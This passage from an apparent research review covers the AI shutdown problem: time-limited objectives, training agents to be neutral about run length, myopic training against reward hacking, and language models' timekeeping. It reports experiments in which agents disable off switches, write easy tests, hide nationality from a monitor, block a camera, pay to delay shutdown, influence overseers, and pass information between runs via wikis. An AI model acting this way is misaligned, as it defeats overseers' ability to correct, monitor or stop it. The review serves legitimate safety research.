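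The earlier account also mentions a theorem by Audere about two conditions that an agent seemingly has to meet to be useful and safe to shut down. Audere proves that any agent meeting both has circular preferences. Thornley thought this obstacle could be overcome but said that work remained.

### Recklessness

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs has little reason to behave well in order to keep running. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99 per cent likely, and honest work makes it 1 per cent likely. If the agent survives, it earns another 100 dollars either way. An ordinary agent would work, because working is worth about 100 dollars on average and stealing about 3. A neutral agent would steal, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

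According to the earlier account, any agent that accepts shutdown must behave like this. Suppose the agent can either keep earning 2 dollars while people prepare to shut it down, or earn only 1 dollar and disable the off switch. The probabilities and payoffs match those for stealing and working, respectively. An agent that cares only about money must treat the two decisions alike, so if it would work honestly rather than steal, it would also disable the switch.

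Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to care about not stealing. If the retrained agent places no value on theft, it will prefer honest work at each run length, and it will still leave the off switch alone. Designers could correct one fault after another this way, if they can tolerate the harm each fault does before they notice it.

Recklessness also makes it harder to judge how useful these agents are. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to satisfy POST, measured performance relative to the length of the run. An agent can therefore score well even if its own behaviour causes people to shut it down almost at once.

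## Experiments with trained agents and language models

In the proofs and calculations so far, the agent has exactly the objective its designers wrote down. But designers who train an agent control only the rewards and the training method, so the agent may pursue something else, including a goal with no deadline.

### Whether an end date is harder to learn

The forum essay about an AI that collects stamps for one day at a time suggests that a goal of collecting as many stamps as possible may be simpler than a goal of collecting as many as possible before 11:59 tonight, because it doesn't have to specify a time. If training favours simple goals, the agent may learn the goal without the deadline.

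A goal's simplicity matters most when training rewards the one-day goal and the unlimited goal equally. Suppose trainers score the agent at the end of each day, and nothing it does today affects tomorrow. The agent would then act the same way and earn the same reward under either goal, so simplicity could decide which one it learns. If the agent can instead give up one stamp today to gain ten tomorrow, pursuing the unlimited goal earns it less reward today, so training on daily reward discourages that goal. Designers could deliberately include such trades in training, but only the ones they think of.

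The evidence for the simplicity claim is weak. The essay cites general research on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, but that research does not compare goals with and without end dates. The length of a goal in English is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a network to represent. An agent whose training runs all ended after a hundred steps might learn only what to do at each step, with no goal that extends past the hundredth.

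The essay also gives an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity. Suppose the agent wants only blue stamps, and loses reward by passing up the others. If training happened to make it care about later days, it might start collecting every colour so that its trainers wouldn't correct its preference for blue. It would then get more reward each day, so training on daily reward would reinforce its concern for later days. This is also conjecture, but if it is right, training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't guarantee that its goal will be short-term.

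### Agents trained on immediate reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents trained only on immediate reward would sacrifice some of it for later steps. Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| | The agent defects now | The agent cooperates now |
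|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step, the same structure as Xu and Hubinger's button but with smaller numbers. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers want an agent that considers only the present step, so an agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

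The agents observed nothing, and in most of the experiments the whole policy was one number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained them with a discount factor of γ = 0, so later rewards had no weight. With REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updated on immediate reward alone, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more common when the copying happened more often.

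Part of the explanation is that the copying step can select for results over a longer period than any learner optimises for. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last few steps. The agents then cooperated only when the outer layer counted reward over more than one step.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when the copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues think it was picking up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to receive the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. This is how evidential decision theory would assess the choice, although nothing in these agents reasons about decisions. If the previous action matches the present one with probability p, cooperating is worth −(1 − p) on average and defecting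 is worth 1/2 − p, so cooperating looks better when p is above 0.75. (The threshold is not in the paper.)

Q-learning can produce the same error without any population. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Most of an agent's experience of each action comes from long spells of taking that action, so its estimate for cooperating can be as high as its estimate for defecting. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and in the other two it learned to defect.

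These results support the forum commenter's prediction that a series of short-sighted agents would learn to defect under policy-gradient training and to collude under population methods. They also show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't determine how short-sighted the trained agent's behaviour will be. It is less clear whether such an agent has acquired a long-term goal. In a discussion of the stamp collector, one reader argued that this kind of selection produces habits that earned reward in the past, and another replied that it would favour agents that can plan. This experiment can't settle the disagreement, because an agent whose policy is a single probability can only have a habit.

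Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the next learner to arrive benefits from the previous one's cooperation. This resembles the suggestion of using a different trading agent every day. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without population-based training, though with ten learners and copying at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

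The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation, where a program recommended news articles and its choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among programs more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a program can pass a test of short-sightedness just because it learns poorly.

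### Optimising one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers have since applied short-sighted training to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an agent earns a high reward by a strategy its designers would reject. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent at each step to maximise

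(reward for this step) + (an overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be later).

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards the agent actually receives at later steps. Leaving them out means the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick now that would earn reward later. The overseer provides the foresight, much as in the forum suggestion that people could make Holtman's short-sighted agent useful by scoring its actions on their expected long-term effects.

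Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step:

- In a programming task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests from a description of a problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests and for passing them, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were too easy.
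- In a loan task, the same model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality, but the data make nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary.
- In a small grid, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one block and then pushes both into the hole for two rewards.

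MONA prevented the trick in all three tasks. In the programming task, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests it had not seen. In the loan task, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, while the ordinary agent scored higher. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's results fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. One pair of summaries described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

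The grid experiment comes closest to testing how long a time limit should be, because Farquhar and colleagues could vary the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With accurate approval, the agent did the job properly when it optimised one step at a time, but blocked the camera when given longer horizons. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent did the job well without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for time limits, but the designers could find the right horizon because they knew the agent might block the camera and could watch for it.

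An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer's approval would probably not have taught it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough. Much of the reward that MONA gave up in their experiments was reward nobody wanted the agent to earn, so the experiments give little idea of how much performance it would lose on tasks where a surprising plan is a good one.

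The method also leaves some incentives unchanged. A model can still cheat within one step, for example by writing code that looks up the expected answers to its own tests. It can also try to mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 critique of myopic training by Richard Ngo, who has a further objection. The stamp-collecting essay illustrates this objection with a programming agent. A person rewards the agent for each new feature according to how many users the feature seems likely to attract. The agent may learn to predict the number of users and choose whatever raises it. It would then be planning for the long run even though every reward was immediate.

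In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model, which acted somewhat like a helper. They rewarded the agent's summary based on the result instead of an overseer's approval. The agent was trained one step at a time, but it learned to steer the copy's decisions by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, because the results counted towards its own reward. The copy already existed, though, and its work ended with the decision, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of helper such an agent would build.

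### Rewarding agents for varying how long they run

There has been more experimental work on Thornley's proposal than on deadlines. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small grids to satisfy POST, the condition that an agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The grid contains three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent does best by collecting the 2 in a short run and the 3 in a long run.

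The agent plays many rounds in the same grid and can't remember earlier ones. In round i it receives, for a coin of value c,

λ^(N − (i−1)/L) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the same length as the current one, L is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If the agent has chosen the short run in all ten previous rounds, the formula multiplies its reward by about 0.59 for another short run and by about 1.69 for a long one. The agent does best by varying the length, and since it can't remember its earlier choices, it can only do this by choosing at random.

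They measured two properties. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of run it has chosen. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is:

−(the sum, over every length, of its probability × log₂ of its probability).

With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0 and an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. An agent that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores about 0.47.

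After 131,072 rounds, ten agents trained this way averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten agents trained on the plain value of the coins averaged 0.20 for neutrality, because they nearly always pressed the button, and 0.94 for usefulness. The new reward therefore reduced usefulness only slightly by this measure, which ignores the extra coins that an agent could collect by always choosing the longer run.

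Dividing by m evens out the rewards for different lengths, but nobody would know m exactly in a real task. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another test without the division, in which one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A takeover worth 10³⁰ times ordinary work, as in EulersApprentice's example, would be far outside that range.

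In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural network agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids the agents had not seen in training.

| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, plain reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
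| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents with plain rewards did better than the others on the grids they had trained on and worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the other agents from memorising particular grids.

In 2022, David Dalrymple suggested time-limited utility functions as a way to make an agent prefer shutdown after a certain time. Thornley and colleagues think such a timer would help, but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. Cullen and colleagues also comment on the idea, but it isn't among the three proposals for the shutdown problem that they say researchers have tested on trained systems.

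### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and it never chose an inferior option. A version trained on the plain reward chose the long run every time.

They then offered both versions a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward but lowered the reward at each length of run, so an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would decline. The version with the plain reward influenced the overseer in 91 per cent of cases, and the other in 47 per cent. That is a large drop, but a model that had learned to choose between two options at random would score about the same as the second version.

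A later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, deals with this objection by testing two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 questions in which the model can give something up to make a longer run more likely.

| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of questions where paying is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.62 | 59 per cent |
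| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.30 | 1 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 0.42 | 53 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 0.23 | 0 per cent |

Choosing at random would have moved the averages towards 0.5, but both ended well below it. The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so the low averages also support Thornley's prediction that POST will carry over to choices with uncertain outcomes. Qwen otherwise behaved much as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved the result at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so sacrificed nothing. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its result at every length, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid the subject.

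Both models are still some way from neutral, because if they picked answers at random according to these probabilities, they would pay in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The payments were also only numbers in a written question, and the models had no actual shutdown to avoid.

None of these experiments lets an agent build another agent, so the evidence for the successor problem is still limited to proofs, arguments and Holtman's simulations of an agent that doesn't learn. Researchers could easily test it directly by training a model to maximise what happens before T, then offering it a helper that stops at T and another that doesn't stop but uses slightly fewer resources. The argument from small costs predicts that the model will choose the helper that doesn't stop, but a trained model might choose the other if it has picked up people's habit of switching things off when they have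 finished with them.

### Whether language models can keep time

An agent that can't tell how much time has passed can't keep to a deadline, whatever its objective. Early tests of this ability in language models gave mixed results. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had models judge how long dialogues had lasted, answer questions from users in a hurry, and navigate a game called BombRush under growing time pressure. The models showed some awareness of passing time, which varied with their size and reasoning ability. They could, for example, shorten their answers for a hurried user without losing accuracy.

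*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether models look information up again when an earlier answer may be out of date. A person would check a share price again after an hour but not the height of a mountain. Adding the elapsed time to each message brought most of the models no closer to people's judgements, and the few that improved did so by at most 1 to 4 per cent. The models therefore had trouble using the elapsed time even when they were given it.

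In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated the terms of a job. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. They did worse when the limit was in clock time and they were told it only at the start, but often did much better when they were told the remaining time at each turn. A limit in turns seems to give these models some of the advantage that a program has when it counts its own steps.

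*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the largest and most recent set of measurements. It gave three current models 222 tasks in programming, computer use, research and other work, and asked them to work for a set time. Each model did each task three times, with a different requested time for each run, ranging from one minute to 60 hours. All the models could check a clock. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 per cent of the requested time.

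| Model | On time | Too short | Too long | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4 per cent | 55 per cent | 41 per cent | A factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 per cent | 13 per cent | 48 per cent | A factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 per cent | 3 per cent | 34 per cent | A factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

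A model that is off by a factor of 2.9 works for about 21 minutes or nearly three hours when asked to work for one hour. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, so it ran over when the requested time was short and stopped early when it was long. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where it could always improve something. Fable ran in Claude Code and the other models in Codex, but most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when each ran in the other's software.

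These models often stop when they consider the job done, unlike an agent with an unlimited goal, which always has a reason to keep working. Sol tended to stop even with time left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs, and in 14 of them the model appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. This behaviour doesn't fit either an unlimited goal or a deadline very well, and it is weak evidence against the idea that training naturally produces agents that never finish.

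Astra's misses were mostly small overruns, typically of about 15 per cent on the shortest requests. Astra may have run over for the same reason that the broomstick keeps pouring when its clock might be fast. The instruction asked for a "full" period of work, so stopping early would break it, while running slightly over would carry no penalty. But a model that is merely slow to finish its last step would produce the same figures, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

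Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models to estimate how long a finished run had taken. Removing the time information from the run's record multiplied the typical error by five for Sol, two and a half for Astra and nearly two for Fable. These models therefore base much of their estimates on timestamps and similar clues, which other people or the agent itself could alter.

A capable agent may also look for such clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. According to the investigation, the agents used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end, and public wikis to pass information between runs. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the agents wanted to outlast a deadline, since nobody had given them an objective that ended at one.

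None of these timing studies tests the argument about clock uncertainty. They measure how well a model keeps time when a person asks it to, while the argument concerns an agent that gains nothing after T and isn't sure whether T has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's method of removing time information could create that uncertainty. Researchers could then reward a model for work done before T and vary the loss, k, from working late. They could see whether the model stops at the predicted probability, k/(g + k), and whether it keeps going when k is zero.
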